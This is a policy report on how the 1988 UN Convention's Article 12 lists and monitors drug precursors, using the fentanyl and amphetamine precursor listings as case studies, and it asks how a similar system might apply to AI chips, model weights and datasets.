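# Scheduling AI training inputs on the model of the 1988 drug-precursor tables

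## How the 1988 Convention controls drug precursors, and which AI inputs are compared with them

Governments control trade in the chemicals used to make illegal drugs through the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances (the 1988 Convention). A conference of 106 states adopted it in Vienna on 19 December 1988, and it came into force on 11 November 1990. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. Most of the text is about police and courts (extradition, confiscation, searches of ships), but Article 12 covers chemicals, which it divides into two lists, Table I and Table II. Before a substance is added, a board of experts assesses its lawful uses and its role in making illegal drugs, and a commission of governments then votes.

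If governments agreed to forbid some kinds of AI training or some uses of AI models, they would face a problem familiar to drug officials, because the forbidden activity would depend on traded goods that many people want for ordinary reasons. Governments could list those goods and monitor the trade in them, as Article 12 does with chemicals. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to do this on the Article 12 model, so the AI system in this comparison is hypothetical. It is meant to show which parts of the chemical system would still work for chips, model files and data.

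### Why drug control reached solvents and acids

Two earlier treaties govern the drugs themselves. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opiates, cocaine and cannabis, among others, and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers stimulants, hallucinogens and sedatives. Neither does much about ingredients. The 1961 treaty lets governments control a substance that is "convertible into a drug", an idea that goes back to a 1931 convention on opium and coca products. The 1971 treaty has no such clause and covers only substances that act on the nervous system, so it missed lysergic acid, which has no such effect but can easily be turned into LSD by a chemist.

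Both treaties also have a catch-all, under which parties use their "best endeavours" to supervise, as far as is practicable, any other substance that might be used in illicit manufacture. According to the official United Nations Commentary on the 1988 Convention, someone pointed out during the 1961 negotiations that water was such a substance. The duty was too broad to require any particular action. Article 12 of the 1988 Convention replaces it with specific duties for named substances. The Convention's preamble attributes a rise in clandestine drug making to easy access to chemicals (United Nations, 1988), and the premise of Article 12 is that producers who cannot get the chemicals will make fewer drugs.

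Controlling precursors by name is difficult because a drug can usually be made in more than one way. Methamphetamine can be made from 1-phenyl-2-propanone (P-2-P). A maker who runs short of P-2-P can use ephedrine or pseudoephedrine instead, or make P-2-P from phenylacetic acid, which has many lawful industrial uses. All four substances are now in Table I. The treaty has no rule for how far up the production chain controls should go, and governments have decided one substance at a time.

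The 1988 Convention's tables list precursors, reagents and solvents, but officials call them all precursors, and this report does the same from here on. To a chemist, a precursor is a substance that ends up wholly or partly inside the molecule of the finished drug. A reagent takes part in the reaction but leaves little or nothing of itself in the product, and a solvent only dissolves other substances.

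The tables began with 12 substances. The number rose to 22 in 1992, after interested countries held discussions and a single party submitted a notification. The December 2024 edition (United Nations, 2024) has 28 entries in Table I and eight in Table II, and some entries cover a group of closely related substances. The tables also include the salts of listed substances, except the salts of hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Table salt is a salt of hydrochloric acid, so Table II would otherwise include it.

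### The Board and the Commission

The expert body is the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB, or the Board), established in 1968 under the 1961 treaty. The UN Economic and Social Council elects its 13 members, three from candidates nominated by the World Health Organization (WHO) and ten from candidates nominated by governments. According to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation to the chemical industry, members serve five-year terms, can be re-elected, and act in a personal capacity, independently of governments. The 13 members are unlikely to have all the chemistry expertise the work requires, and the Board has set up an Advisory Expert Group to study the substances under review.

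The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (the Commission) is a political body of 53 member states elected by the same Council. The Board gives it scientific advice on precursors. The Commission also votes on the drugs themselves under the 1961 and 1971 treaties, with scientific advice from the WHO. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission followed WHO recommendations in listing two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid.

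The Board also monitors whether governments comply with Article 12, but Article 22 gives it only limited powers. It may ask a party for information, then call on it to correct the problem, and if the party does not, bring the failure to the attention of the other parties, the Council and the Commission. The most a government risks by ignoring the Board is a published report, in which it may have its own views included.

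### From notification to legal force

Any party, or the Board itself, may start the listing process by notifying the UN Secretary-General that it has information which might justify adding a substance to one of the tables, and it must supply that information. The same procedure applies to removing a substance or moving it from one table to the other. Potassium permanganate, for example, entered Table II in 1992 and is now in Table I. The United Nations Commentary warns that a lack of evidence of diversion, meaning the transfer of a chemical from lawful to unlawful channels, is not enough reason to remove a substance, since it may just mean that the controls are working.

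The Secretary-General passes the notification to the parties and the Commission, and to the Board if a party sent it. In practice every country receives it, party or not. Governments then send comments and data, now through a questionnaire. The Board's assessment relies heavily on these replies, but many governments do not reply. In July 2023 the United States proposed controlling the fentanyl precursor 4-piperidone, which was uncontroversial. According to the United Nations' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2024), 60 governments and the European Commission had answered by 10 November. That is about a third of the treaty's membership.

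Next the Board applies the test described below. If it finds that the substance meets the test, it must send the Commission an assessment that covers the likely effect of listing on both lawful use and illicit manufacture. It may also recommend how governments should monitor the substance.

The Commission then votes. Under Article 12(5), the Board's assessment is "determinative as to scientific matters", but the Commission must also consider "any other relevant factors", and it "may" list the substance but is not obliged to. (Disputes over ketamine and cannabis concern how much a scientific assessment can bind a vote of this kind.) A listing needs two thirds of the Commission's whole membership, or 36 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The threshold is lower for narcotic drugs under the 1961 treaty, which requires only a simple majority of the members present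 and voting.

The Secretary-General communicates the decision to all states, and 180 days later it takes full effect for every party, including those that voted against it, because Article 12 has no opt-out. A party that objects can ask the Economic and Social Council for a review within the same 180 days. The other parties, the Commission and the Board have 90 days to comment, after which the Council may confirm or reverse the decision. Requesting a review does not suspend or delay the decision.

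The process is slow. Listing 4-piperidone took almost seventeen months from the American letter, even though no responding government objected to controlling the chemical. The letter was sent on 5 July 2023, the Board finished its assessment on 23 November, and the Commission took the matter up at its March 2024 session. The 180 days then ran from the Secretary-General's notice of the decision, and the listing took effect on 3 December 2024, the date of the revised United Nations tables.

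### The licit-use test

Article 12(4) asks the Board for two findings:

- that people "frequently" use the substance in the illicit manufacture of a controlled drug;
- that the volume and extent of that illicit manufacture creates "serious public health or social problems, so as to warrant international action".

On the way to those findings the Board has to take several things into account:

- "the extent, importance and diversity of the licit use of the substance";
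- how possible and how easy it would be for lawful users to turn to something else;
- how possible and how easy the same switch would be for illicit manufacturers.

The extent, importance and diversity of a chemical's use can vary independently. Ergometrine, a Table I substance that doctors use against bleeding after childbirth, has a small market but is very important. Toluene, in Table II, goes into a great many products and has a wide range of users. A chemical could also sell in enormous volume to a single industry. Its use would then be large in extent but not diverse, and it would be much easier to supervise because officials would have only a handful of customers to track.

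Control places little burden on lawful users who can easily switch to a substitute, but it also achieves little if illicit manufacturers can easily switch. The best candidate for listing is therefore a chemical that traffickers need but industry could replace, and few chemicals can meet both conditions. The Board's guidelines, which the United Nations Commentary summarises, are meant to keep this part of the assessment based on evidence. They direct the Board to count the chemically suitable alternatives and to ask which of them illicit manufacturers have actually used, how often governments have reported such use, and how easy the conversion is. Other factors are the number of different drugs and production methods that rely on the substance, and the size, frequency and geographical spread of seizures.

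Article 12 sets no fixed threshold for lawful use. It does not specify what share of a chemical's world output must go to illicit drug makers before the chemical qualifies for listing, or what volume of legitimate trade would exempt it. It also puts no number on "frequently". The Board weighs lawful use as one factor in its assessment. Sulphuric acid, acetone and hydrochloric acid are all in Table II, although they are among the most common industrial chemicals. A substance with no lawful use is not listed automatically, because the Board must still find frequent illicit use and serious harm. Several recent entries are designer precursors, which are close relatives of listed chemicals made to avoid the controls, and the Board marks them as having no known legitimate use.

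Under an open-ended test like this, a chemical company cannot work out in advance whether its product will qualify, and two boards with the same data could reasonably reach different answers. But the test also lets the Board treat a few kilograms of one chemical as more serious than a tanker of another, which is probably right, since the drugs made from them differ so much in potency.

The serious harm in the second finding is the harm that the drug does, and the chemical itself may be harmless. The Board does not have to establish the drug's harm afresh, because it can rely on WHO reviews and the Commission's earlier decisions to control the drug, along with any newer information. Article 12 therefore relies on the 1961 and 1971 treaties for its idea of what is illicit, and a list of AI inputs would have nothing comparable to rely on.

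### What a listing obliges governments to do

Article 12(1) sets out each party's general duty to take the measures it deems appropriate to prevent diversion, and to cooperate with other parties to that end. To divert chemicals, traffickers set up front companies or buy through brokers. They forge import permits, or use a genuine one several times. They label drums "solvent" to hide the chemical's name from customs officers, or route them through a free port and repack the contents there. Where the law applies only above a certain quantity, they buy just under that quantity from several sellers. In the cleverest scheme in the United Nations Commentary, a manufacturer with a real product orders the controlled chemical for that product and quietly orders an uncontrolled substitute as well. The firm puts the substitute into the product and sells the controlled chemical to traffickers, and its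 books show nothing wrong.

Article 12(8) requires parties to monitor manufacture and distribution within their own territory, in whatever way they think fit. They may, but need not, control all the firms involved, license premises, require permits for particular operations, or limit stockpiles beyond normal business needs.

International trade is another matter. Article 12(9) binds every party, for both tables, to

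- run a system for monitoring international trade, in close cooperation with industry, so that suspicious orders come to light;
- provide for the seizure of a listed substance when there is sufficient evidence that it is meant for illicit manufacture;
- warn the other governments concerned, as soon as possible, about a shipment that looks destined for illicit use, with the reasons for thinking so;
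- require proper labels and shipping papers, with the substance's listed name, the quantity and the names of the firms at each end;
- see that those papers remain available for inspection for at least two years.

Companies mostly do the work of spotting suspicious orders, since they know their customers far better than any ministry does. A treaty can bind only its parties, so each government must pass national law requiring its own manufacturers and traders to report them.

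Article 12(10) adds pre-export notifications, which the exporting government sends to the importing government before a shipment leaves. Each notification names the exporter, the importer and the substance, and gives the quantity, the expected date of dispatch and the expected point of entry. An early draft would have required one for every export of a Table I substance. Members of the European Economic Community led the opposition, arguing that most of this trade is legitimate. The conference agreed on a narrower rule, under which the exporting country must send notifications only if the importing country has requested them through the Secretary-General.

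That right to ask for notices is now the only legal difference between the two tables, as the Board stated in its 2023 assessment, reproduced in the United Nations document on 4-piperidone. Article 12 gives no criterion for choosing between them. In practice the difference is small, because a number of governments have also asked for notices on Table II substances, and the Secretary-General passes those requests on.

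Since 2006, governments have sent these notices through PEN Online, a system run by the Board. They used it to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to a United Nations news report. The Board counts about 500,000 notices since the launch and says recipients have viewed 85 percent of them. That leaves roughly 75,000 unopened, and an unread notice adds no protection beyond any checks made by the exporter's own government.

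The remaining duties concern information. Parties report to the Board every year on their seizures, on methods of diversion, and on any unlisted chemical whose use in illicit manufacture is significant. A government that shares commercial details can require the recipient to keep trade secrets confidential, but the 1988 conference refused to let governments use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information.

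Article 3 requires parties to make it a criminal offence to manufacture, transport or distribute listed substances, or other materials and equipment, "knowing that they are to be used" for illicit drug production. Courts may infer this knowledge from the facts. The treaty does not make careless selling an offence, but Article 24 allows parties to adopt stricter rules.

### Exempt preparations, and equipment

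Article 12(14) exempts pharmaceutical preparations. It also exempts other mixtures from which the listed substance cannot easily be recovered, including many everyday products such as paint thinner and nail polish remover. Read literally, the recovery condition may apply only to these other mixtures, which would exempt every medicine, however simple the extraction. The drafting history gives this reading some support, because early versions exempted only medicines and had no such condition, and the drafters added it when they extended the exemption to industrial products. The Board nonetheless takes the condition to apply to medicines too. The United Nations Commentary agrees, chiefly because traffickers had by then begun to buy medicines on a large scale for the chemicals in them.

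Equipment and unlisted materials come under Article 13, a single sentence that tells parties to take the measures they deem appropriate against trade in such goods, and their diversion, for illicit production. It provides for no table of equipment, no assessment by the Board and no vote, so each government decides what to watch. Monitoring cement and ice, both of which drug makers use, is impractical, but tableting machines are specialised enough for governments to monitor closely. Many goods fall somewhere between, and whether they are worth watching depends on the place. Grow lights, for example, are less suspicious in a district full of commercial greenhouses than in one without any. British police once discreetly monitored outboard motors in one area after intelligence that a laboratory planned to stir its batches with them. Machines built purely for drug making have no lawful trade from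 which to be diverted, so officials can at most monitor the components.

Governments have lately paid more attention to Article 13. According to INCB's *Technical report on illicit drug manufacturing equipment* (2025), tableting machines are the equipment that authorities in every region most often report seizing, and most of the seized machines were new, commercial products. Mexico News Daily's *UN approves a Mexico-led initiative to curb synthetic drug production* reports that in March 2026 the Commission adopted Mexico's resolution on the article, which singles out tableting and encapsulating machines. The resolution is a recommendation, so there is still no binding list of equipment.

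Since the late 1990s, the Board has kept a surveillance list of substances outside the tables that traffickers are likely to seek, with advice for governments and industry on what to do about them. The list is an intermediate measure between the tables and Article 13. The Board can change it without a Commission vote, and it creates no treaty duties, but some governments have extended their national controls to the substances on it. Since 2022, governments have also been able to exchange voluntary export notices for chemicals outside the tables through a lighter version of PEN Online.

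### Accelerators, model weights and datasets

The comparison with AI takes in three inputs, and a few terms have to come first.

Training produces an AI model. A computer runs the model on a very large number of examples, compares each output with the desired output, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Training the largest models takes months on many thousands of chips.

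Those chips are accelerators, which do large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. This multiplication makes up most of the work in training. Graphics processors are the best-known accelerators. The same chip can also run a finished model for customers, and many accelerators can simulate weather or render film scenes, so possession of one reveals little about its owner's purpose.

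Model weights are the numbers produced by training. Together with a fairly short description of how to combine them, they are the working model. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Once people have copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

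Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. This lets the developer reproduce some of the strong model's ability without having its weights.

A dataset is a collection of examples that a model learns from: text, images, computer code, laboratory measurements, or the answers collected for distillation. Many datasets come from public web pages. Others, such as certain biological measurements, require expensive experiments and exist in few places.

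These inputs fit the chemical categories unevenly. Weights used as the starting point for further training are closest to a precursor in the strict chemical sense, because they become part of the new model. The strong model in distillation is more like a reagent, which shapes the product without becoming part of it. A dataset falls between the two, since the model absorbs much of it but the dataset itself remains intact. An accelerator is equipment, so on a strict analogy it would fall under Article 13 with tableting machines. But Article 13 contains no test, only an instruction to take whatever measures seem appropriate. Article 12 has a test based partly on lawful demand and substitutes, which are as relevant to chips as to solvents, so all three inputs are assessed under Article 12.

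The test also needs an equivalent of "illicit manufacture". For drugs, the 1961 and 1971 treaties specify which substances are controlled and which ways of making them are lawful, but AI has no equivalent schedules. The term used here is "prohibited end use", which means training or using a model in breach of an agreed international rule. Such a rule might forbid training runs above a certain size without inspection, or forbid the use of any model to design a pathogen. The definition is a placeholder, since governments would first have to agree on the rules, and it is deliberately narrow. If a buyer obtains chips in violation of one country's export law but uses them to train a model that no international rule forbids, there has been no prohibited end use.

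## Fentanyl precursors, 2017 to 2026: the listing procedure at work and the chemicals that took their place

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for anaesthesia and severe pain. Clandestine laboratories also make it, and it is so potent that a few kilograms of a suitable precursor chemical are enough for millions of doses. Since 2017 the Commission has added seven fentanyl precursors to Table I in three votes. Nobody opposed listing the latest two, 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone, at any stage, so their case is close to the best the Article 12 procedure can do. A board for AI inputs that copied the procedure would be unlikely to act faster.

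### From the American letter to legal force

The American Secretary of State began the process with a letter complaining that traffickers kept switching to chemicals outside international control and asking for a recommendation before the Commission met the following March. According to an appendix, which the United Nations later circulated to the Commission, 69,943 overdose deaths in the United States involved fentanyl in 2021, or 21.6 for every 100,000 people, up from 5.7 in 2016.

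The whole process took 517 days. The June date in the table is inferred by counting back 180 days from the day the listing took effect.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States notifies the Secretary-General | 5 July 2023 | – | 0 |
| The Secretary-General sends out the proposal and two questionnaires | 3 August 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| The Board sends the Commission its assessments | 23 November 2023 | 112 | 141 |
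| The Commission votes | 19 March 2024 | 117 | 258 |
| The Secretary-General notifies all states of the decision | about 6 June 2024 | 79 | 337 |
| The listing takes effect | 3 December 2024 | 180 | 517 |

The Board's part was fairly quick. Governments had 57 days to fill in the questionnaires, one for each chemical, and got a reminder two days before the deadline. The Board counted the replies on 10 November and finished both assessments thirteen days later. That completed the scientific work, but another 196 days passed before the Secretary-General gave notice of the decision. The recommendations had to wait for the Commission's March session, and the notice, for which the treaty sets no deadline, took 79 of those days. Article 12 fixes only the last 180 days of the process.

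According to the unofficial minutes in CND Blog's *Item 5. Implementation of the international drug control treaties (Tuesday morning)*, each chemical needed 36 votes and received 50, with none against and no abstentions. The Dominican Republic voted for both precursors, after abstaining that morning on five drugs that the WHO wanted controlled.

The 517-day count starts late, however, since control took about five years from the first incidents. The Board told the Commission that incidents involving these chemicals went back to 2019, and it had published information on 4-piperidone since 2020 and on 1-boc-4-piperidone since 2021. The Board could have sent a notification itself instead of waiting for the United States.

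The controls took longer still to reach the companies that make and sell the chemicals, because those companies answer to national law. The European Union controlled the two chemicals in 2025, according to the British Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2026). In China, an emergency order by six government departments brought them under national licensing on 20 July 2025, 229 days after the treaty date, according to notices for exporters from CIRS Group (*Six departments impose emergency controls on two precursor chemicals effective July 20*) and APA Engineering. In February 2026 the British government was still asking Parliament to approve controls in Great Britain on ten precursors that EU law already covered.

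Customs officers identify goods by numerical codes that the World Customs Organization revises every few years. Separate codes for the new chemicals are not due until the next edition, in 2028. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) asks governments to adopt interim codes, but governments can decline. Without separate codes, trade statistics group the new precursors with other chemicals.

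### Why the lawful-use question was easy

The Board found very little lawful use. Most of the governments that replied were "unable to identify and quantify legitimate uses" of either chemical. With a few exceptions, they reported trade only in very small amounts for research and development. No government expected difficulties from a listing, and the Board concluded that controls would have "no adverse effect on the availability" of the chemicals for legitimate purposes. It left national authorities to design controls that would still let researchers buy what they needed.

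A government that cannot identify any lawful use may not have looked hard. About two thirds of the treaty's parties did not reply, and ministries are unlikely to know about laboratories that buy a few grams from a catalogue. But a mistake here would have done little harm, because research laboratories can cope with a licence and no factory would have closed for lack of 4-piperidone.

The Board found that both chemicals were "frequently used" illicitly, though it acknowledged that the evidence was thin. It reported only that incidents had occurred in North America and Europe, and added that the true extent might be larger because few laboratories could recognise the substances. It also argued that the number and size of seizures must be judged against fentanyl's potency, which it put at 10 to 100 times that of heroin. In practice, the Board therefore needs fewer incidents to call a use frequent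 when the drug is more dangerous.

Both chemicals were substitutes for precursors already in Table I. The Board treated this as a reason to list them, because leaving them out would have undermined the earlier listings, although the ease of switching to another chemical would seem to count against listing. By the Board's reasoning, each listing creates a case for listing whatever traffickers turn to next. The Board also pointed out that most known ways of making fentanyl can involve 4-piperidone, so controlling it might hinder the production of new variants of the drug.

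The Board had faced a slightly harder case in 2017, because the two chemicals then before the Commission, NPP and ANPP, had a recognised use in making fentanyl for medicine. IDPC's *The INCB and the scheduling of precursors at CND 2017* (2017) reports that Werner Sipp, then the Board's president, told the Commission that listing them would not interfere with the supply of medical fentanyl, and that the vote was unanimous. His assurance was plausible because the lawful customers were pharmaceutical manufacturers, which governments already license under the 1961 treaty. A chemical used by one regulated industry is much easier to monitor than one that goes into paint, plastics and cleaning products.

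The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network of organisations critical of current drug policy, objected to Sipp's broader claim that the listing showed the treaties protecting public health. It argued that people who think they are buying heroin in an illicit market may get a far stronger drug, whereas in a legally regulated market they would know what they were buying. This is an objection to drug prohibition, and no assessment of NPP or ANPP could have answered it. But it does expose a limit of the Article 12 test, which does not require the Board to compare the harm of a controlled market with the harm of a legal one.

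### Seven chemicals and what came after them

The first two fentanyl precursors, NPP and ANPP, came under international control in October 2017. Three more, 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl, followed in November 2022, and 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone were added in December 2024. According to the American letter, traffickers started using the last two chemicals after governments had controlled the other five.

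The dates only partly fit that account. If incidents with 4-piperidone or its derivative began in 2019, traffickers were using at least one of them three years before the 2022 controls took effect. They were probably using several chemicals at once and changing the proportions as the law changed. This is harder for governments to deal with than one chemical simply replacing another, because the replacement is already in use when governments list the original.

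Traffickers also kept using chemicals that were already on the list. In 2023, six years after its listing, ANPP was the most seized of the fentanyl precursors then under international control. Authorities seized more than 580 kilograms of it, while annual lawful trade was two grams. Mexico reported another 113 litres of ANPP solution of unknown strength. NPP had a larger lawful trade and no notable seizures. INCB suspects that traffickers get ANPP from unregistered operators or from what it calls a grey market, at the edge of regulation.

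Hundreds of kilograms of ANPP cannot have been diverted from a lawful trade of two grams, so somebody must be making it for illicit use. This matters for any system based on Article 12, because the article's controls, such as pre-export notifications and customer checks, are meant to stop diversion. For a chemical with almost no lawful trade, a listing mostly gives police and customs a clear legal reason to seize it, which is useful but closer to an ordinary ban than to trade monitoring.

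By 2023 the next candidates for control had already appeared. American authorities reported seizing 6 kilograms of 1-CBz-4-piperidone, the first seizure of the chemical known to the Board. The Board regards it, another derivative of 4-piperidone, as designed to get round controls. The authorities also seized 650 kilograms of 2-phenethyl bromide, which is not under international control either. Both seizures took place before the Commission voted on 4-piperidone.

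### Listing a family

A designer precursor exploits the fact that the tables name particular molecules. A chemist changes a small part of a listed molecule, the result has a different name, and a customs officer who checks it against the tables finds nothing. The buyer then reverses the change or uses the new substance directly. (Chip designers have done something comparable with processors that fall just below an export-control threshold.)

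At the same session in March 2024, the Commission tried to preempt this by adding 16 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants, the group that includes methamphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy). Nine are P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and eight of its esters, and the other seven are esters of a related acid already in Table I. An ester is a compound of an acid with an alcohol, so an acid can form a different ester with each suitable alcohol, and illicit manufacturers can use these esters interchangeably. None of the 16 has a known legitimate use.

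For 2023, INCB reported seizures of almost 56 tons of P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and its esters, and almost 45 tons of the related acid and its esters. The Board estimated that these quantities could have produced about 15 tons of amphetamine or methamphetamine and 17 tons of MDMA. The first incidents with P-2-P methyl glycidic acid dated from 2012, so governments took twelve years to list it.

For 12 of the 16 substances, however, nobody had reported a single seizure. According to the minutes on CND Blog, the Board acknowledged this but argued that the unseized esters were so similar to the seized ones that traffickers could switch to them immediately. It cited a Commission resolution of March 2022 that encourages governments to act against such chemicals in advance. But the treaty requires the Board to find that people frequently use "the substance" in illicit manufacture, and it is hard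 to see how a substance that nobody has found could meet that condition. The argument works only if the whole family counts as one substance. The Commission accepted it and approved each of the nine P-2-P chemicals by 50 votes to none. There was no manufacturer to object, so nobody had a reason to contest this reading of the treaty. The reading would meet more resistance in a field where an untested member of a family might be a company's next product.

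Even then, the Commission listed individual chemicals rather than a whole family. It voted separately on the acid and on each of eight of its esters, then put the esters in a footnote to the acid's entry. A trafficker could again avoid the tables by ordering a ninth ester.

Several countries have gone further and control families of chemicals by description. American law names 4-piperidone and also covers its carbamates, a class of derivatives that includes 1-boc-4-piperidone. The United States therefore controlled 1-boc-4-piperidone without naming it, whereas the United Nations needed a separate questionnaire, assessment and vote to do so. Canada has extended its listing of 4-piperidone to all derivatives and analogues. China now controls every ester of the two acids in the 2024 decision, including the ninth ester, which the treaty does not cover.

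Descriptions of this kind shift work from governments to companies, as figures in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) show. Experts from EU bodies, Belgium and the Netherlands compared three ways the law could cover roughly 100 potential designer precursors of amphetamine-type drugs: naming every substance, describing families of derivatives in words, or giving a general chemical formula with variable parts. A long list is tedious but easy to use, because each known chemical has a registry number that a company can search for in its stock records. Checking whether a company handles a newly controlled substance takes an estimated one or two hours with that number, but seven to twelve hours without it, because someone has to work out whether the company's products fit the description.

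The European Commission estimates that the check would cost each company between €36 and €320 for each new substance. Twelve hours at the Commission's own wage rate would cost nearly €430, so the upper figure looks a little low. About 1,200 European speciality chemicals companies would have to make the check. The sums are small, and they buy protection against substitutes that do not exist yet. The larger risk is that a broad description also covers a substance that later proves useful. The Commission therefore wants its ban to cover only derivatives that are practical for traffickers, with exemptions for research.

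### How far the tables lag behind

Since 2012 the Board has run a secure platform, the Precursors Incident Communication System, on which police, customs and regulators share details of seizures and suspicious shipments. Users reported more than 500 incidents in the year to 1 November 2024, involving 147 substances. Only 18 of those substances, or 12 percent, were in the tables.

The figure counts kinds of chemical, so a substance that turned up once has the same weight as one that arrived by the ton. Fourteen of the 147 were cutting agents and similar additives, which nobody would expect to find in Table I. The reporting year also ended a month before the 18 substances that the Commission had approved in March came under control. Even a working list would produce some of the gap. If control makes a chemical risky to buy, traffickers buy others, and the share of unlisted chemicals among the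 incidents goes up. A low share of listed chemicals therefore can't establish how much the list deters traffickers.

INCB treats the figure as a serious warning and has other evidence that the tables cover too little. By late 2024, about 50 countries had put at least one unlisted chemical under national control, and 66 governments had reported seizures of such chemicals. The Board also has large gaps in its information. Only 81 of the 191 parties had sent their annual report by the June 2024 deadline, and 115 had done so by November. Only 33 governments supplied any information about methods of diversion and manufacture. The Board counted 26 parties that had sent no annual report for ten years or more. Because it depends on governments to tell it which chemicals to assess, the Board will miss any that they do not look for or do not report.

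### The surveillance list and voluntary notices

The Board's surveillance list of chemicals outside the tables includes both individual substances and what the Board calls extended definitions, which are descriptions that cover the common derivatives of a chemical. In effect, the Board already practises family listing, but only in a non-binding document. In 2024 it sent governments a separate list of the specific substances that fall within those definitions, presumably because customs officers find names easier to use than descriptions.

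A symbol on the list marks substances with no recognised legitimate use. 1-CBz-4-piperidone was on the list when American authorities seized it, so a supplier who consulted the list would have had a reason to refuse the order. In 2024 and 2025 the Board added common cutting agents, precursors of new psychoactive substances (which imitate controlled drugs), and the precursors of nitazenes, a family of very potent synthetic opioids.

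Governments send voluntary notices about unlisted chemicals through PEN Online Light, a version of PEN Online. They had sent 2,400 in total by July 2025, according to INCB's presentation to the chemical industry, whereas they send 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year for chemicals in the tables. Importing governments have objected to about 13 percent of the voluntary notices, compared with 8 percent of the notices for listed chemicals in the year to November 2024.

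Objections mostly concern three bulk chemicals that also account for most of the notices: caustic soda, acetic acid and gamma-butyrolactone (GBL), an industrial chemical that is also a precursor of the sedative GHB. China, which reports many of its GBL exports through such notices, told the Board that it had stopped 39 shipments of the chemical in 2022, almost 510,000 litres in all. One would expect a voluntary system to work mainly for chemicals like these, because an honest exporter of GBL has a real customer and loses little by declaring the shipment. A firm that makes designer precursors for traffickers has no reason to tell its government, and nobody else trades in them. Voluntary notices can therefore help a good deal with chemicals that have a large lawful trade, but they do very little about the substances for which governments most want a faster remedy.

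### The European proposal

On 3 December 2025, a year to the day after the treaty listings took effect, the European Commission proposed a single law to replace the EU's two regulations on precursors, one for internal and one for external trade. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives the rapid increase in designer precursors as a main reason. It also notes that the older, dual-use precursors are widely traded. About 4,000 licences and registrations were active in the EU in 2023, in industries from fragrances and batteries to water treatment, and most of the companies involved are small.

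The proposal sorts chemicals by lawful use far more explicitly than Article 12 does. According to the Home Office's summary, companies would need a licence for high-risk chemicals that also have significant legitimate uses. They would only have to register for widely used bulk chemicals, and controls on these would mainly cover trade with countries outside the EU. Designer precursors would have their own category, with a general ban on supplying, importing, exporting, possessing or using them.

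The European ban would make trade in a covered chemical unlawful unless the buyer fitted an exception, whereas Article 12 leaves trade in listed chemicals lawful and has officials look for suspicious orders. A laboratory that wanted a small amount for research would first notify the authorities, and the notification would be valid for up to six months. Larger amounts, or uses other than research, would require a licence. The European Commission could define whole chemical families and would keep lists of legitimate substances that the definitions did not cover. National authorities could temporarily seize other goods on the basis of risk, and online marketplaces would have to report suspicious activity.

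Ordinary traders would get simpler rules in return. Companies would declare the total quantity they planned to trade over a period instead of seeking an authorisation for every shipment. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* cites an expected saving of €25.27 million a year in administrative costs.

The expected effect on drug production is far less certain. The European Commission estimated that its plan could cut the availability of precursors for illicit manufacture by 60 percent. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such studies, asked for a detailed explanation of that figure. In response, officials rewrote the description of their method and gave more prominence to its caveats, so the figure is best read as an aspiration.

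The proposal was still before the European Parliament and the member states in June 2026, according to *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), written for the Parliament's research service. Most of the rules would apply only three years after the law entered into force, so even if the legislators finished in 2027, the ban on designer precursors would not start until 2030.

### China's export letters

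China has meanwhile used a quicker method. Chinese exporters need a letter of non-objection before they can send certain chemicals to particular countries and regions. On 1 May 2024, the government extended this requirement to 24 more chemicals, none of them under international control. At China's request, the Board also entered the 24 in PEN Online Light so that importing governments would learn of planned shipments.

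This control by destination requires no finding of frequent use, no assessment of lawful demand and no two-thirds majority. The exporting government can apply it to the countries where the problem is worst and leave its other trade unchanged. If the exporter is a dominant supplier, the control may achieve more for the importing country in a few weeks than a notification to the Secretary-General achieves in 517 days.

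A national export control is also easy to undo. A treaty listing stays in force until the Commission votes to remove it, whereas a government can relax its own export rules at any time, or tighten them as part of a deal on tariffs or another matter unrelated to drugs. A national control also covers only one country's exports. Australia reported that the fentanyl precursors it seized in 2023 came from Belgium, China, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The 14 seizures totalled only 100 grams, but buyers evidently had a choice of suppliers.

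### Has any of this reduced the supply of fentanyl?

In the Board's best example, from March 2025, three months after the latest listing took effect, governments used PEN Online to stop a three-ton shipment of 1-boc-4-piperidone. The shipment could have produced between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*, reports the Board's figure of up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. That figure appears to be based on the top of the range, at about two milligrams per dose, and the bottom would give around 700 million.

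The episode is good evidence that the listing had an effect. Before December 2024, no importing government had a treaty right to advance notice of shipments of this chemical. Once notices existed, an order for three tons would have been conspicuous, since lawful buyers mostly want small research quantities. The near absence of lawful use had made the Board's assessment easy, and it probably made this shipment easy to spot as well. A suspicious three-ton order of a solvent would be much harder to pick out.

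But the mechanism depends on the exporter declaring the chemical under its real name. And authorities can seize a chemical without a treaty listing. In 2023, American officials seized 2.5 tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone on its way to Mexico, when US law covered the chemical but the treaty did not yet. The listing gave other governments a similar opportunity and let them act before the goods arrived. It is unknown whether the buyers of the three tons went without or ordered from someone else.

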